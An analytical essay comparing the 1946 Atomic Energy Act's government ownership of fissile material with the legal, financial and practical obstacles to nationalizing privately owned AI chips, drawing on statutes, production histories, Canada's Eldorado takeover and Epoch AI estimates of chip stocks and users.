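# Why AI chips are harder to nationalize than fissile material was in 1946

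## What the United States nationalized in 1946

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the American atomic program from the Army to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. It also ended private ownership of plutonium and enriched uranium and made the Commission the owner of all such material in the country, including any produced later.

The law is an obvious place to look for anyone who thinks a government should take charge of advanced AI. Atomic weapons depended on a scarce physical material, and the state took ownership of it. AI models depend on scarce physical processors, and the state could in principle take ownership of those too. Whether that would be harder than it was in 1946, and why, is the question here. The case for "harder" has four premises:

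1. In 1946 the federal government already held the fissile material.
2. Nobody else bought or sold it.
3. AI chips belong to private owners, who trade them.
4. Taking property of that kind costs more, and reaches less of it.

Nationalizing AI chips would be harder, though not impossible, because it would take more legal process and more public money, and would leave a larger share of the goods outside the state's hands. The claims about 1946 are the easiest to check because the Act is short and the government has since declassified much of the production record. They hold up well, though they are complicated by the fact that the Act also covered some things owned by people outside the government.

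### Terms

Fissile material is plutonium, or uranium enriched in the isotope uranium-235. About 0.72 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which can't. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. According to *Consistency Tests for the Declarations of U.S. Fissile-Material Production* (von Hippel, 2011), uranium enriched above 20 percent counts as highly enriched and usable in weapons, and the Hiroshima bomb held about 60 kg at 80 percent. In a reactor, neutrons turn some of the uranium fuel into plutonium, which a chemical plant then separates out.

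The 1946 Act defined "fissionable material" more broadly than a bomb designer would need. The definition had no 20 percent enrichment minimum, so it covered even slightly enriched uranium. The Commission could also add any other material it found capable of releasing substantial energy through a chain reaction.

The Act used the term "source material" for uranium and thorium that had not yet been enriched or converted, and for their ores if rich enough. The Commission could also add to this list, but only with the President's approval.

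An AI chip is a processor built or used for the arithmetic of AI models, such as a data-center GPU (graphics processing unit, usually made by Nvidia), a Google TPU or an Amazon Trainium. Gaming GPUs can do some of the same work but are a separate case. Because chips differ greatly in speed, analysts usually count them in H100-equivalents. A chip's H100-equivalent is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of one Nvidia H100, a data-center GPU from 2022, so a chip with twice the H100's rate counts as two. Atomic historians similarly compare batches of uranium at different enrichments by the mass of uranium-235 in each. The H100-equivalent is a rougher measure because it leaves out memory and the links between chips.

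Nationalization is the transfer of legal title from private owners to the state. Restricting who may buy a chip, or ordering a supplier to serve the military first, is not nationalization because the owner keeps title. By this definition, if no one privately owned fissile material in 1946, the Atomic Energy Act transferred no title when it passed, and "nationalized" mainly refers to a rule about future ownership.

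When the federal government takes private property, the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay just compensation, which courts normally set at fair market value. This works for a truck or a building, but a good that nobody sells has no market price.

### Section 4: the plants

Section 4 of the Atomic Energy Act made it unlawful, with a few exceptions, for any person to own a facility for producing fissile material or to produce the material. The Commission became the "exclusive owner" of such facilities. The definition of a facility included any important component specially designed for one. Except for research, nobody could make, transfer or acquire this equipment without a license from the Commission.

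The main exception covered small research installations. A facility was exempt from state ownership if it was both useful for research and, in the Commission's opinion, unable to produce enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Congress left this capacity threshold vague, specifying neither the amount of material nor the number of months.

The Commission could operate the state-owned plants itself or hire contractors to run them. The Act barred contractors from subcontracting any part of the work without permission and required them to file reports, admit inspectors frequently and follow the Commission's security rules. At least once a year the President decided how much fissile material the plants should make.

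### Section 5(a): title, possession and loans

In section 5(a)(2), the central clause, Congress gave the Commission "all right, title, and interest" in any fissile material within or under the jurisdiction of the United States, "now or hereafter produced". The statute itself transferred ownership, so no inspector had to find the material first and no court had to approve a seizure.

Three kinds of owner could ask for payment: anyone who had an interest in fissile material when the Act passed, anyone who owned another substance when the Commission declared it fissile, and anyone who lawfully made fissile material in privately financed research. If a chemical company had run a small research reactor in 1947 on uranium it had bought, the uranium would have remained the company's property because it was source material. The plutonium that formed in the uranium would have belonged to the Commission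 from the start, and the Commission would have owed the company just compensation for it.

The clause also separates title from possession. The Commission could let such a company keep the plutonium in its laboratory, but "no person shall have any title" in it. The Act thus provided for the government to own material that was in private custody.

Section 18 defines "person" to include companies, universities, foreign governments, and the United States itself and all its agencies except the Commission. The ban on ownership therefore applied to the Army as well as to private firms. Under section 6, the armed forces could have fissile material or finished weapons only when the President directed the Commission to deliver them. Because the Army held the material in 1946, this definition probably had more practical effect than anything Congress wrote about private owners.

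Under Section 13, the Commission decided what compensation was just. An owner who disagreed received half of that sum and could sue for the rest of their claim in the Court of Claims or a federal district court. If the Commission set $100,000 for a batch of material and the owner thought it was worth $160,000, the owner received $50,000 and had to sue for the other $110,000, including $50,000 that the Commission had already conceded.

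Automatic title applied only within American jurisdiction, which included the territories, the possessions and the Panama Canal Zone. Elsewhere, the Commission had to buy fissile material or acquire it in some other way, as section 5(a)(5) authorized.

Section 5(a)(3) backed the government's title with criminal prohibitions. Sixty days after the Act took effect, it became a crime to possess or transfer fissile material without the Commission's authorization, to import or export it, or to take part, directly or indirectly, in making it abroad. An offender faced up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The maximum rose to twenty years and $20,000 if the offender meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. If the intent was to injure the United States, a jury could recommend life imprisonment or death.

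Once the Commission owned and possessed the material, it had to lend some of it out. Section 5(a)(4) allowed it to distribute material for uses including research and medical therapy, free or for a charge, while keeping title. Congress directed it to distribute enough for "widespread independent research", as far as was practicable, but no applicant could get enough to build a bomb. The Commission had to recall material from anyone who ignored its safety standards or used the material for a purpose not stated in the application. It could not distribute any to foreign governments, or to anyone for use outside American jurisdiction.

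Industrial users came last. Under section 7 they needed a license, which the Commission could not issue until some civilian use had become practical, the Commission had reported on the likely social and economic effects, and the report had been before Congress for ninety days of session. Congress expected that a civilian industry might develop, and it said in the opening section that the effects of civilian atomic energy "cannot now be determined". This procedure is rather good evidence that there was no market in 1946, since legislators could require a report and a waiting period without interrupting any existing business.

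### Section 5(b): ore and uranium stay private

Congress left the ownership of unenriched uranium unchanged. Mines had owners, and prospectors were looking for new deposits in the hope of selling what they found. A person could own uranium ore in the ground without reporting it, and still owned it after digging it up. The owner then needed a license to sell, deliver or export the ore, and a buyer needed one to receive it, unless the Commission considered the quantity unimportant.

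The Commission could require reports on who held source material and where it went, but not on ore still in the ground or where reporting would discourage independent prospecting. It needed the owner's consent to explore for deposits on private land, but not to carry out inspections.

Section 5(b)(5) also directed the Commission to "purchase, take, requisition, condemn, or otherwise acquire" as much source material as it judged necessary, with just compensation for anything it took without the owner's consent. The Commission could guarantee prices for deliveries within a set period to encourage private sellers to keep producing.

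On public land, which it already owned, the government reserved the uranium and thorium for itself, subject to valid claims held on the day of enactment. If somebody later extracted reserved ore and the Commission wanted it, the Commission paid for the discovery and digging, plus a profit, but not for the value of the mineral itself. Congress also barred claims by people who had learned of uranium deposits on public land through confidential work on the bomb project.

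The two regimes look like this side by side:

| | Fissile material | Source material |
|---|---|---|
| Title | The Commission owns all of it from the day of enactment | Private owners keep theirs; the state reserves deposits on public land |
| Keeping it | Only with the Commission's authorization | No license needed, though the Commission may require reports |
| Selling or delivering it | Nobody but the Commission has title to sell; transfers need its authorization | License needed, except for small quantities |
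| Exporting it | Ban | License needed |
| Payment | Just compensation to any former owner | Purchase price, guaranteed price, or just compensation after a requisition |
| Maximum penalty, no hostile intent | Five years and $10,000 | Two years and $5,000 |

So the Act gave the government ownership where no market existed and mostly relied on licenses where one did, though the Commission could requisition any private stock of uranium it judged necessary. The government was also already an enormous buyer of uranium. Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program* gives a 1942 goal of about 1,500 metric tons of uranium oxide, and about 9,100 metric tons acquired by the start of 1947.

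### The stock in 1946

The government kept its fissile material figures secret long after the war because anyone who had them could estimate how many bombs the country could build. The historian Wellerstein (2025) reconstructs the early figures in *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories*, using copies of the Army's secret official history that different reviewers released in different decades with different deletions.

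For uranium, he had a legible graph and a set of numbers recording shipments of uranium-235 to the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos from Y-12, the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that did the last step of enrichment. Y-12 had shipped 231 kg by 30 December 1945 and 1,041 kg by 29 December 1946. He finds that output was mostly constant at about 70 kg a month from the spring of 1946, so a straight line between the two dates is a fair guide. It gives roughly 700 kg at the beginning of August, when President Truman signed the Act. The Hiroshima bomb had used about 50 kg of uranium-235.

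The plutonium stock is harder to estimate. The only public source for it is a poor microfilm scan of a graph with two curves, neither clearly labeled. Wellerstein measured the curves in pixels and concluded that one shows kilograms of plutonium separated at Hanford, the production site in Washington State. On that reading, Hanford had separated about 227 kg by the end of August 1946 and 269 kg by the end of December. The wartime detonations of July and August 1945 and the 1946 tests in the Pacific had used about 24 kg. Wellerstein checked the curve against a separate Hanford record of shipments in the first four months of 1947, which total 36 kg. His curve rises by about 33 kg over the same months, which is close enough to trust it to within perhaps a tenth.

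The federal government's later accounts roughly agree with these figures. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Highly Enriched Uranium*, a history released in 2006, lists production of 391 kg of uranium-235 in 1945 and 1,538 kg in 1946. The sum, nearly two tons, overstates the stock because some of the same atoms appear in the table twice. Much of the output came from the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, at enrichments too low for a bomb, and served as feed for the machines at Y-12. According to von Hippel, most of Y-12's own product, a little over a ton in all, also went back in as feed.

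The Department and Wellerstein also differ on Y-12's output through 1946, giving 695 kg and 1,041 kg respectively. The Department may have counted in fiscal years, which then ended on 30 June, as it did in its companion history of plutonium. That would explain most of the gap, because interpolating linearly between Wellerstein's figures gives about 640 kg for mid-1946. This seems the most likely explanation, though it is inferred from the numbers.

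The U.S. government owned all of the country's plutonium but did not know exactly how much it had. *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944-2009* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2012) reports an unresolved discrepancy of 2.4 metric tons over 65 years and identifies the mid-1940s to 1970 as the least certain period. The Department's statisticians had better instruments and computers for the later decades.

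At the end of 1946, the United States had about a ton of uranium-235 and about 245 kg of plutonium, excluding what bombs and tests had consumed. As solid metal, all of it would fill less than a hundred liters.

The 1946 stock was also a very small fraction of what the country would eventually make. American production reactors made 103.4 metric tons of plutonium over their whole history, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Plutonium Acquisitions*. Hanford's output through 1946 was about a quarter of one percent of that, and the fraction for uranium-235 was smaller still. Congress settled who owned fissile material when more than 99 percent of it had yet to be made. AI chips already have owners, and a law nationalizing them would come afterwards.

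### Who held it, and the handover

Through 1954, according to the U.S. Department of Energy, the government owned all fissile material (the Department uses the later legal term, "special nuclear material"). Contractors held the material and worked in government-owned plants. This arrangement dated from the war. In the fall of 1942 the Army's Manhattan Engineer District, which ran the bomb project, bought 54,000 acres in Tennessee for what became Oak Ridge. When copper ran short, the Army borrowed almost 14,600 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the magnets at Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant, according to the Department's uranium history.

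The contractors were large private companies that did much more than supply labor. According to the Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI), the chemical company DuPont built the experimental reactor and a pilot separation plant at Oak Ridge that prepared the way for Hanford. This work gave DuPont no claim to plutonium.

The federal government owned all three production reactors at Hanford in 1946, and the Army shut one down that March to make it last longer. About once a week, a small convoy of trucks carried the finished plutonium to Los Alamos, another federal site, on a 36-hour drive along a route that federal officers controlled.

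Under these conditions the handover was administrative. Section 9 required the President to transfer to the Commission every interest the United States or its agencies had in fissile material, atomic weapons and their parts, production plants, and the related patents, technical data and contracts. Truman did so through Executive Order 9816 at the end of December 1946. Lobner's chronology of the American program dates the Commission's takeover of the research and production facilities to 1 January 1947. Because the contracts moved with the plants, the companies could keep operating them for the Commission. Nobody had to agree on a price, since the federal government was on both sides of the transfer.

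If the Energy Department's statement is right, nobody outside the government owned fissile material when the Act passed, so section 5(a)(2) did not require the Commission to pay anyone that day. This conclusion rests on one general sentence in a history written six decades later, not on claims files. Some laboratory may have had a trace of plutonium that it regarded as its own, which could be checked in the Commission's compensation records and the docket of the Court of Claims. Any such claim would have been tiny next to the stock that the Army had made, stored and guarded from the beginning.

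### Market or danger

The argument about markets explains the contrast between fissile and source material very well, but danger explains it nearly as well. Fissile material is the explosive itself, while uranium ore is several large industrial steps away from it. Congress might have drawn its line based on danger alone.

The text supports this. The research exemption in section 4 depends on whether a facility could make enough material for a bomb, and the loans in section 5(a)(4) must be less than that amount. Other provisions make sense only if legislators also cared about trade: the guaranteed prices, the requirement that landowners consent to exploration, and above all the rule against reporting requirements that would discourage prospectors. With a monopoly on uranium ore, the Commission would have had to do all the prospecting itself.

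Patents are the useful test of how far nationalization went, because they were private property and some covered inventions closely related to the bomb. In section 11 of the Act, Congress revoked every existing patent on an invention useful solely for producing fissile material or for using it in a weapon, with just compensation, and barred new ones. If an invention also had other uses, the owner lost the patent rights only for those two purposes. Owners kept their patents on civilian uses of atomic energy, but the Commission could declare such a patent to be affected with the public interest. The Commission and its licensees could then use the invention in return for a reasonable royalty.

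The inventions had no posted price, so a Patent Compensation Board of Commission employees heard applications for payment. In setting the amount, the Commission had to weigh how useful and novel the invention was, how much it was used, and how far federal money had paid for the research. It could also consider what the owner had spent developing the invention, and could pay in a lump sum or in installments. An inventor who thought the award too low had thirty days to appeal to the Court of Appeals in Washington, which had to accept the Commission's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them.

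This counts against a strong version of the argument. Private owners did exist here, and ownership entitled them to a hearing and payment, but Congress still took their rights when it thought the invention dangerous enough. A Congress that feared AI chips as much as the Congress of 1946 feared the bomb might do the same to chip owners, who could count only on a hearing and payment.

But the patents were legal rights, which the government could revoke without seizing or storing anything. The owners of uranium, a physical good that was already traded, mostly kept their property. AI chips resemble uranium in being physical goods with a private trade, and fissile material in being essential to the feared product. The 1946 Act offers no example of a good with both a large private trade and a direct role in the danger. Fissile material acquired something like a large private trade only later, with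 civilian nuclear power, and in 1964 Congress ended mandatory government ownership of it.

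## What a civilian market changes

A civilian market exists where private buyers and sellers trade a good at an observable price, for uses of their own. If such a market makes state ownership harder, it should be possible to say how. It helps to split the idea into four marks, because a good can have some of them and lack others:

1. Private buyers would want the good even if the state bought none of it.
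2. Outsiders can observe its price.
3. Somebody loses a use if the state takes the good away.
4. Private investment renews the supply.

A civilian market makes AI chips harder to nationalize. Private buyers own the chips, so the government must pay them, and they can sue or lobby. A visible market price gives courts a basis for compensation, which raises the bill but makes it quicker to settle. Seizure also hurts the owners' customers, who lose services that run on the chips and normally get no compensation. And if private money funds new supply, a government that takes this year's chips may have to pay for next year's too.

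Fissile material had almost no civilian market in 1946. The weapons program was nearly the only user, nobody quoted a price, and no private investor had paid for the plants. Enriched uranium acquired the features of a civilian market one at a time over the next quarter century, so that period is a better test of their effects than any single year.

### Private reactors, public fuel

The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1954) allowed the Atomic Energy Commission to license companies to own and run reactors, including reactors that sold electricity. But Congress found it "essential to the common defense and security" that the United States keep title to all fissile material in the country, including the material in reactor fuel, and it repeated the 1946 clause that gave the government that title.

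A utility with a commercial license applied to the Commission for enriched uranium. The Commission lent it the fuel for a fixed period and charged for its use, taking into account the material's energy value and how far the project would advance peaceful atomic energy. The utility paid separately for whatever its reactor consumed. Plutonium that formed in the fuel belonged to the government from the start, and the Commission owed the utility a "fair price" for producing it. The Commission also set this price, based mainly on the plutonium's value for the government's own purposes. It could give the utility's actual costs as much weight as it thought equitable.

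In 1946 Congress promised just compensation to anyone who lawfully made fissile material with private research money, treating the material as property taken from them. The 1954 Act kept just compensation only for people who already owned a substance when the Commission added it to the list of special nuclear materials. Licensed producers never owned what they made, so the government took nothing from them, and the Commission could set the production fee by its own formula.

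Under every license, the licensee also had no rights in the material beyond those the license granted, could not build a weapon with it, and had to protect the government against damage claims. The Commission could recapture the fuel under the Act's section on war and national emergency.

This market met two of the four marks. Utilities wanted the fuel for their own reasons, and their customers would have lost electricity without it. But the Commission set the price, and the government still paid for every enrichment plant. People who look to the 1954 Act for lessons about AI tend to think of its other half, which let private companies commercialize the technology under one federal regulator. *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (De La Bruyère and Picarsic, The National Interest, 2025) praises the Act for this. But that regulator also owned the fuel, lent it out and was its only lawful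 customer.

### How the government gave up title

President Lyndon Johnson signed the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act, which covered fissile materials, on 26 August 1964. The act repealed the ownership clause, deleted the finding that government ownership was essential, and ended the government's title to any material it owned solely because of that clause (U.S. Congress, 1964). Fissile material that the Commission had made or bought for itself stayed government property until the Commission sold it.

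The best direct statement of the motive for ending mandatory government ownership is Johnson (1964), *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*. He called mandatory ownership "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry" and promised that the law would meet "the needs and the desires of private enterprise" while the government kept the control it needed. He also said the law had complete bipartisan support. Because this was a signing-day speech, it's fair to look for motives in the law's timing and provisions as well.

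In December 1963 the Jersey Central Power and Light Company announced that it would build a large reactor at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, which its own study had found competitive with a coal or oil plant. It was the first American utility to choose nuclear power on purely economic grounds. A company planning to run a reactor for decades had reason to buy its fuel in advance and own it. Congress also amended the rule on liens to cover the nuclear material as well as the reactor, which suggests that it expected lenders to accept fuel as security.

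The Commission had its own reasons, though the evidence for them is circumstantial. Johnson had ordered a 25 percent cut in the production of enriched uranium for the government, and the new Act let the Commission sell enrichment as a service, so a utility could buy uranium from a private mine and pay a government plant to enrich it. Mining companies gained private customers and some protection from foreign competition, because the Commission could not enrich foreign uranium for use in American reactors to the extent that this would threaten the domestic uranium industry.

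Private ownership was also a burden. A utility that had been using government fuel for a charge would now have to raise the money to buy it. Congress therefore made ownership optional at first and compulsory later:

| Date | Change for power reactors |
|---|---|
| 26 August 1964 | Licensed companies may own fissile material; the Commission may still lease it |
| 1 January 1969 | The Commission may begin to enrich customers' own uranium for a fee |
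| 31 December 1970 | Last day for new leases, and for deliveries of plutonium at a guaranteed price |
| 30 June 1973 | Existing leases must end |

The move from permitting private ownership to requiring it took almost nine years. To ease the transition, the Commission also promised to buy the plutonium that utilities were producing, which had no established commercial use, at up to its estimated value as reactor fuel until a private trade could develop.

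The 1964 Act allowed private ownership of fissile material, but it also gave the Commission power to "take, requisition, condemn, or otherwise acquire" any of it, with just compensation. Before then, the Commission's power to acquire fissile material covered only material outside the country, because the government already owned everything inside. That ownership had been automatic and free. After 1964, the government could still get privately owned material but would have to identify it, take it and pay the owner.

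Danger can't fully explain why Congress ended mandatory government ownership in 1964, though this doesn't prove that the market drove the change. The 1964 Act covered plutonium and highly enriched uranium as well as ordinary reactor fuel, and a kilogram of plutonium was as dangerous in 1965 as in 1946. Congress had concluded that licensing was enough. Nobody could own the material without a license, and the Commission had to refuse any license that would harm national security. A rival explanation is that by 1964 the Soviet Union, Britain and France had bombs of their own, so an American monopoly on title protected less than it had in 1946. That would explain why giving up title had become less risky, but not why Congress wanted to do it.

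Congress also gave up title to nuclear fuel by choice. Nothing suggests that the government couldn't have kept it, and the nuclear power industry had already run on government-owned fuel for a decade. The civilian market made state ownership seem less worth the trouble.

### Whether the monopoly prevented the market

One objection to using 1946 as the case without a market is that the government had prevented a market by making private production of fissile material impossible, first through wartime secrecy and then by law. If the missing market was a result of state control, it can't also explain why state control was easy.

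This is partly right. Companies built reactors after the 1954 Act allowed private ones, and they owned nuclear fuel after the 1964 Act allowed that. The 1946 ban on private ownership probably delayed a market, and without the two later Acts there might never have been one.

The government monopoly delayed civilian nuclear power, but the delay was short compared with the time the technology itself needed. Utilities could apply for commercial licenses from 1954, and the government lent them the fuel, yet they didn't order a reactor on cost grounds until the end of 1963. In 1946 there were no power reactors to use the fuel, so the government was keeping fissile material off a market that had no customers yet. The material existed only because the government had paid for enormous plants that no company would have built on its own.

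Why fissile material had no private market matters little to someone drafting a law, because Congress had no owners to pay in August 1946. The reason does matter for the lesson about timing. A state that claims a good before private buyers appear can prevent private ownership at almost no cost. The United States did that with fissile material in 1946, but the private trade in AI chips is now too established for the same approach.

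### Eldorado, a market that didn't help

The Canadian government nationalized Eldorado, a uranium company that had been selling to private customers since the 1930s. This is a more serious problem for the argument that a civilian market makes nationalization harder.

Eldorado began as a gold company. According to *The Development of the Canadian Uranium Industry* (1962), the prospector Gilbert LaBine and a partner found radioactive ore at Great Bear Lake in 1930. The mine was operating by 1932, and a refinery at Port Hope, Ontario, was producing radium in 1933. Doctors used radium to treat cancer. The Government of Canada gives an average price of about US$60,000 a gram at the time, while TIME's *Radium City* (August 1945) gives Eldorado's price as $25,000. The lower figure may reflect competition, because Eldorado had broken into a market that a Belgian company had monopolized. The uranium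 left over from refining had little commercial value.

There were private buyers and a price, but the company still did badly. The 1962 article describes it as small and unprofitable until the government stepped in, and the mine closed in 1940, when a couple of years' worth of ore had piled up at the refinery. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Eldorado Gold Mines Limited* says the company was close to bankruptcy before the Allied bomb project suddenly needed its waste product. TIME called the company prosperous, citing a $280,000 profit in 1942, but by then the American government had begun ordering uranium.

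The Canadian government acquired the company after British officials asked it to. They made the request to Prime Minister Mackenzie King at a meeting in June 1942, to prevent price competition over a mineral needed for explosives, and King agreed that the government should buy a majority of the shares from the owner. This account comes from histories by Robert Bothwell and Wilfrid Eggleston, excerpted by the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a campaign group. A month later, a secret cabinet order set aside $4.9 million to buy effective control, according to Toronto Metropolitan University's *At the Port Radium dock, sacks of uranium concentrate await shipment*.

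The second step was compulsory. In September 1943, according to CIM Magazine's *Radium's first port of call in Canada*, the government took control of all staking and mining of radioactive minerals. On 27 January 1944 it took over every remaining Eldorado share by order, at $1.35 each. TIME gives a total cost of more than $5 million, or at least 3.7 million shares at that price. Officials told shareholders who complained not to ask questions, and gave them no explanation until after Hiroshima.

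The directors' agreement that $1.35 was fair is weak evidence that it was, because the government had probably been buying control of the company since 1942 and the directors may not have been independent of it. Canadian shareholders also had no equivalent of the Fifth Amendment.

The market failed to protect Eldorado because the company had only two of the four marks, and those only for radium. Nobody lost much when the government took over, because there was already too much radium and the new owner kept the mine and refinery going. American military orders, rather than private investors, were renewing the supply. One company owned everything the government wanted, so the government could take it with a single order.

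The market may even have prompted Canada's takeover of Eldorado. The company sold through a New York dealer, Boris Pregel, who was trying to push the price up. According to The Walrus (2023), British and Canadian scientists in Montreal could hardly get uranium because the American program had claimed Eldorado's planned output for years ahead. Eggleston writes that for a time the Canadian government could not find out what LaBine and his associates had agreed to sell to the Americans. TIME's *Suspicions* reported that the government also acted because officials suspected private sales that broke wartime regulations and an attempt to set up an international uranium cartel. A government has more reason to want ownership when a strategic good is going to the highest bidder on terms it can't see.

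By The Walrus's account, Pregel and two Eldorado managers kept their hold on the supply even after the Canadian government bought and nationalized the company. The government owned Eldorado for well over a year before it knew what was going on inside. The police had to seize the company's records by force in April 1945, and the government later sued for over $2.6 million.

Eldorado shows that a civilian market does not by itself protect private owners. A small market with one seller, little private investment and few users who would miss the good gives owners a price but little protection. The argument that AI chips are harder to nationalize therefore depends on who uses them and how much activity would stop if the state took them.

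### Who uses AI chips, and for what

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates how much AI computing capacity exists and where it goes. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the five American developers that use the most capacity. Use includes research, training (building a model) and inference (running a finished model to answer users). It also includes rented chips, which matters because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

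Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes that chips start running about one quarter after they are sold. On that assumption, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025. The shares in the last column are fractions of that total.

| Developer | Capacity in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
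| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.1 million | | 38% |

If chips take two quarters to come into service, only about 12 million were running, and the five developers' share would be close to half. Either way, a large part of the world's AI chips was used for something other than building or running the best-known models. Epoch AI doesn't fully break down the rest, but its likely candidates are smaller language-model companies, people running openly published models, and work on images, sound, biology, robotics and recommendation systems.

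Google and Meta both use their chips for frontier AI and for older businesses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) starts from Google's statement that about half of its machine-learning capacity serves Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35 percent of that half, through business customers who use Gemini, and 57 percent of the half that Google keeps for itself, for a total of 46 percent of the fleet. By these estimates, about a third of Google's chips serve outside cloud customers, and about a fifth serve advertising, search, maps and similar products. Some of the cloud customers, including Anthropic, are also frontier developers.

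Meta splits its chips roughly evenly between its frontier laboratory and the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Those systems support an advertising business worth over $200 billion a year, and Meta has credited them with much of a 30 percent rise in time spent on Instagram videos. At the end of 2025, Google's and Meta's older businesses together used about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or a tenth of the world total, to run services such as feeds, advertisements and search results.

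Google and Meta don't publish how they divide their chips, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimates of these shares involve a good deal of guesswork. DeepMind's share of Google's chips could be between about a third and two thirds, and the Meta laboratory's share of Meta's chips between a third and 80 percent. But civilian uses would remain at any value in those ranges.

### One chip for both kinds of use

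A government that wanted to nationalize only the chips that train very powerful models would have a hard time identifying them. Nearly all AI computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, so a chip that does this fast is useful for any AI model. Meta's recommendation systems, for example, are large transformers, the same type of neural network that underlies chatbots, and Meta trains them on thousands of GPUs. An operator can switch a chip from one use to another within hours by loading different software.

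The same chips can also pass from one company to another without moving. A list of the chips xAI was using in January 2026 would have been wrong by summer, because xAI had agreed to rent its competitor Anthropic the whole Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, along with part of a second site. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year.

Even a single laboratory uses its chips for both developing models and serving the public. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half its computing capacity for research and training and half for answering about a billion users. If the government took OpenAI's chips to stop it from training a new model, it would also shut down that service. Taking Google's chips would remove the capacity of DeepMind and of every company that rents computing from Google.

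A utility's uranium fuel contained too little uranium-235 for a bomb, and enriching it further took a large plant, which the government owned. The state could tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring it, so it could let the fuel circulate while guarding the bomb material. Chips have no enrichment level to measure. The nearest equivalent is perhaps the size of a site, because training the largest models takes many thousands of chips wired together in one place. A government could take only the biggest sites, which would spare universities and small companies, but it would also take the chips that run recommendation systems and customer services in the same buildings.

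Government ownership wouldn't necessarily end these uses. The fuel leases of 1954 to 1973 show that a government can own a good and leave it with the same user for a charge. If Congress bought the chips and leased them back, Instagram would keep running. These uses would be lost if the government wanted the chips for its own work or wanted them switched off. If it wanted neither, it would be buying the chips mainly to get a veto over how other people use them, and a license might provide that more cheaply.

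### Price and renewal

AI chips clearly have the remaining two marks. Buyers can look up hourly rental prices, and Epoch AI quotes surveys from August 2025 that put an Nvidia H100 at about $1.30 an hour on a long contract and a newer GB300 at $3.96. Those prices move with the market, and had risen by roughly 30 percent by May 2026 as Anthropic and OpenAI sought more capacity. A court valuing a seized chip would therefore have ample price data.

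Private investment matters more for AI chips than it ever did for uranium. The world's stock of AI computing capacity roughly tripled during 2025, so about two thirds of it was less than a year old when the year ended. Companies were on course to spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centers in 2026, and this spending took up most of the operating profits of the largest data-center operators.

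A government that took the existing chips would own a stock that was going out of date, and the companies that had been paying for new chips might stop. A cloud company that lost its chips to a compulsory purchase would hesitate to order replacements, even if it had received a fair price. The US government did not have this problem in 1946 because it was going to pay for the next 99 percent of the fissile material itself.

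Congress has used price guarantees to reassure private suppliers before. In 1946 it allowed the Atomic Energy Commission to offer them to uranium miners, and in 1964 it required the Commission to offer them to utilities for their plutonium. A similar guarantee might keep chip buyers ordering. The government could, for instance, promise to pay at least the purchase price for any equipment it took in the next five years. At the 2026 rate of investment, that promise would have to cover several trillion dollars of equipment.

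## How many AI chips exist and who owns them

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and probably a little over 30 million by the middle of 2026. A government that nationalized AI chips would have to deal on the first day with this entire installed base, which includes the chips and the contracts, loans and services that depend on them. The Atomic Energy Commission, by contrast, inherited a small federal stockpile from the Army.

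Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the stock of AI chips at the end of 2025. The industry calls these five American companies hyperscalers because they run the largest data centers. This concentrated ownership is a good reason to doubt that AI chips are too scattered to nationalize. But others often have rights over a chip or the building that houses it. The company that depends on the chip may rent it from the owner, the owner may rent the building, and a lender may be entitled to the chip if the owner stops paying.

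### Sold and running

Nvidia records a sale when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers. The assembler ships the server to a buyer, who installs it once the data center has room and power. Epoch AI uses CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in renting out AI chips, to gauge the delay. In May 2025 CoreWeave said it took about three months to install new hardware and start earning money from it. By late 2025 it needed only weeks.

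Only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. The rest were in transit, in storage or partly installed. A government that wanted computing power for itself would care mostly about the running chips, but one that wanted to stop anyone else from building a dangerous model would need the others too, since their owners could switch them on within months.

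Neither total includes chips that Nvidia had made but not yet sold. According to Epoch AI, these were part of an inventory worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, about 30 percent of a recent quarter's sales. Both totals include chips that owners have since retired, but Epoch AI thinks this matters little because most of the stock shipped in the last two years.

Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that the total capacity of AI chips sold, measured in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Applying that growth to the initial stock of about 12 million H100-equivalents gives about 31 million by mid-2026.

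That is a rough calculation, not a published total, but an estimate from sales growth gives a similar number. According to Epoch AI, the capacity that chip companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. They sold roughly 5 million H100-equivalents in the first half of 2025, which implies about 13 million in the first half of 2026 and a total of 33 million. Both methods use the same sales data, so their agreement shows only that the arithmetic is consistent.

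If sales kept growing at that rate, the stock reached about 40 million by the end of September 2026. At least one supplier was growing faster. Broadcom, which co-designs and supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter, twice as many as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

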